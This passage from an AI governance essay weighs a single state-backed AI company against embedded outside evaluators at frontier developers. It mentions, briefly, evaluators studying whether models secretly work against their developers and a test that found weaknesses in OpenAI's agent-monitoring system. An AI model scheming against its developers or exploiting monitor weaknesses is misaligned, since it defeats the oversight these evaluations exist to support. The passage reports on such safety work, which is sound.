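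Those benefits depend on keeping new competitors out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. That is much more than the Navy attempted. Chinese developers would still be outside the company and might speed up if they saw the United States combining its best laboratories.

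*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to reduce the danger of an international race. It argues that this would be safer and less open to misuse than a purely American project, and that Washington would do better with willing companies than reluctant ones. Allies would have some leverage because the project would need their resources. But in the paper's account, the American government would make the final decisions after consulting the others, so the allies would have to trust Washington.

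The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main reason for state control. This is a good argument for giving a public authority some say over releases, but it does not show that the authority needs to create a single company. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground an unsafe aircraft without merging the manufacturers.

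RCA's history suggests that a single AI company could become entrenched. Once the government had made it the country's main AI supplier, officials would find it hard to let it fail or to favour a better newcomer. In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission moved FM radio to other frequencies, which made every existing FM receiver obsolete and helped television, in which RCA had invested heavily. Reason magazine cites this decision, but it had to correct the first version of its article because CBS, Motorola and several other companies had led the lobbying. The decision shows that regulators helped established companies at a newcomer's expense, but not that RCA controlled the regulators.

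The government might also defend the company it was supposed to supervise. R Street says that Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake after privatisation in 1996, used its political support to protect its copper telephone network while Germany fell behind other countries in broadband. A private company would have had much the same reason to lobby, but a government that owns shares has more reason to listen, because it loses money when it rules against the company.

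The most serious objection is that a single company would give the government too much power. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without the company's restrictions, it had other customers and the Pentagon could look for other suppliers. With only one developer, a refusal would leave the armed forces without a leading model, so the government would have a strong reason to force the company to comply. If the company agreed, there would be no other developer to refuse. R Street adds that people increasingly use AI to form their opinions, so a government with influence over the dominant model could also affect what they believe.

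Fewer competitors might well mean less haste, but a single company would give too much power to its managers and the President. The gain in safety is also uncertain, because it depends on officials slowing the company down, and they may instead want the most capable model as soon as possible.

### Observers and embedded evaluators

Since September 2026 the leading developers have begun trying a different kind of outside oversight, in which embedded evaluators work inside a company for a time, examine its models and safety practices, and publish what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. It therefore lets outsiders see more than the public does and report their conclusions.

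Anthropic has gone furthest with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

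Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and several evaluators have argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a developer should assess it.

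OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce has only six weeks and cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

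Even so, these evaluators can discover things that the Navy's representative at RCA could not. Bullard attended board meetings and heard what the directors chose to discuss, but the Navy still failed to learn the terms of the Westinghouse merger in time. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses that no one could have found by attending board meetings.

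Another advantage is that evaluators can publish their findings. Bullard reported privately to the Navy, whereas METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report in October and November. This freedom is recent and limited. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. As late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports.

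Even an evaluator with access to all of a company's records could miss behaviour that appears only after a model's release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when several AI systems work together.

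The evaluators also share Bullard's main weakness, which is that they are there at the company's invitation, and the voluntary White House accord does not change that. A government observer could at least report to officials with legal power over the company. Congress could combine the two approaches while leaving the developers as separate companies. It could require every leading developer to admit qualified evaluators, protect the evaluators' right to publish, and let a regulator delay a model when they find a serious danger.
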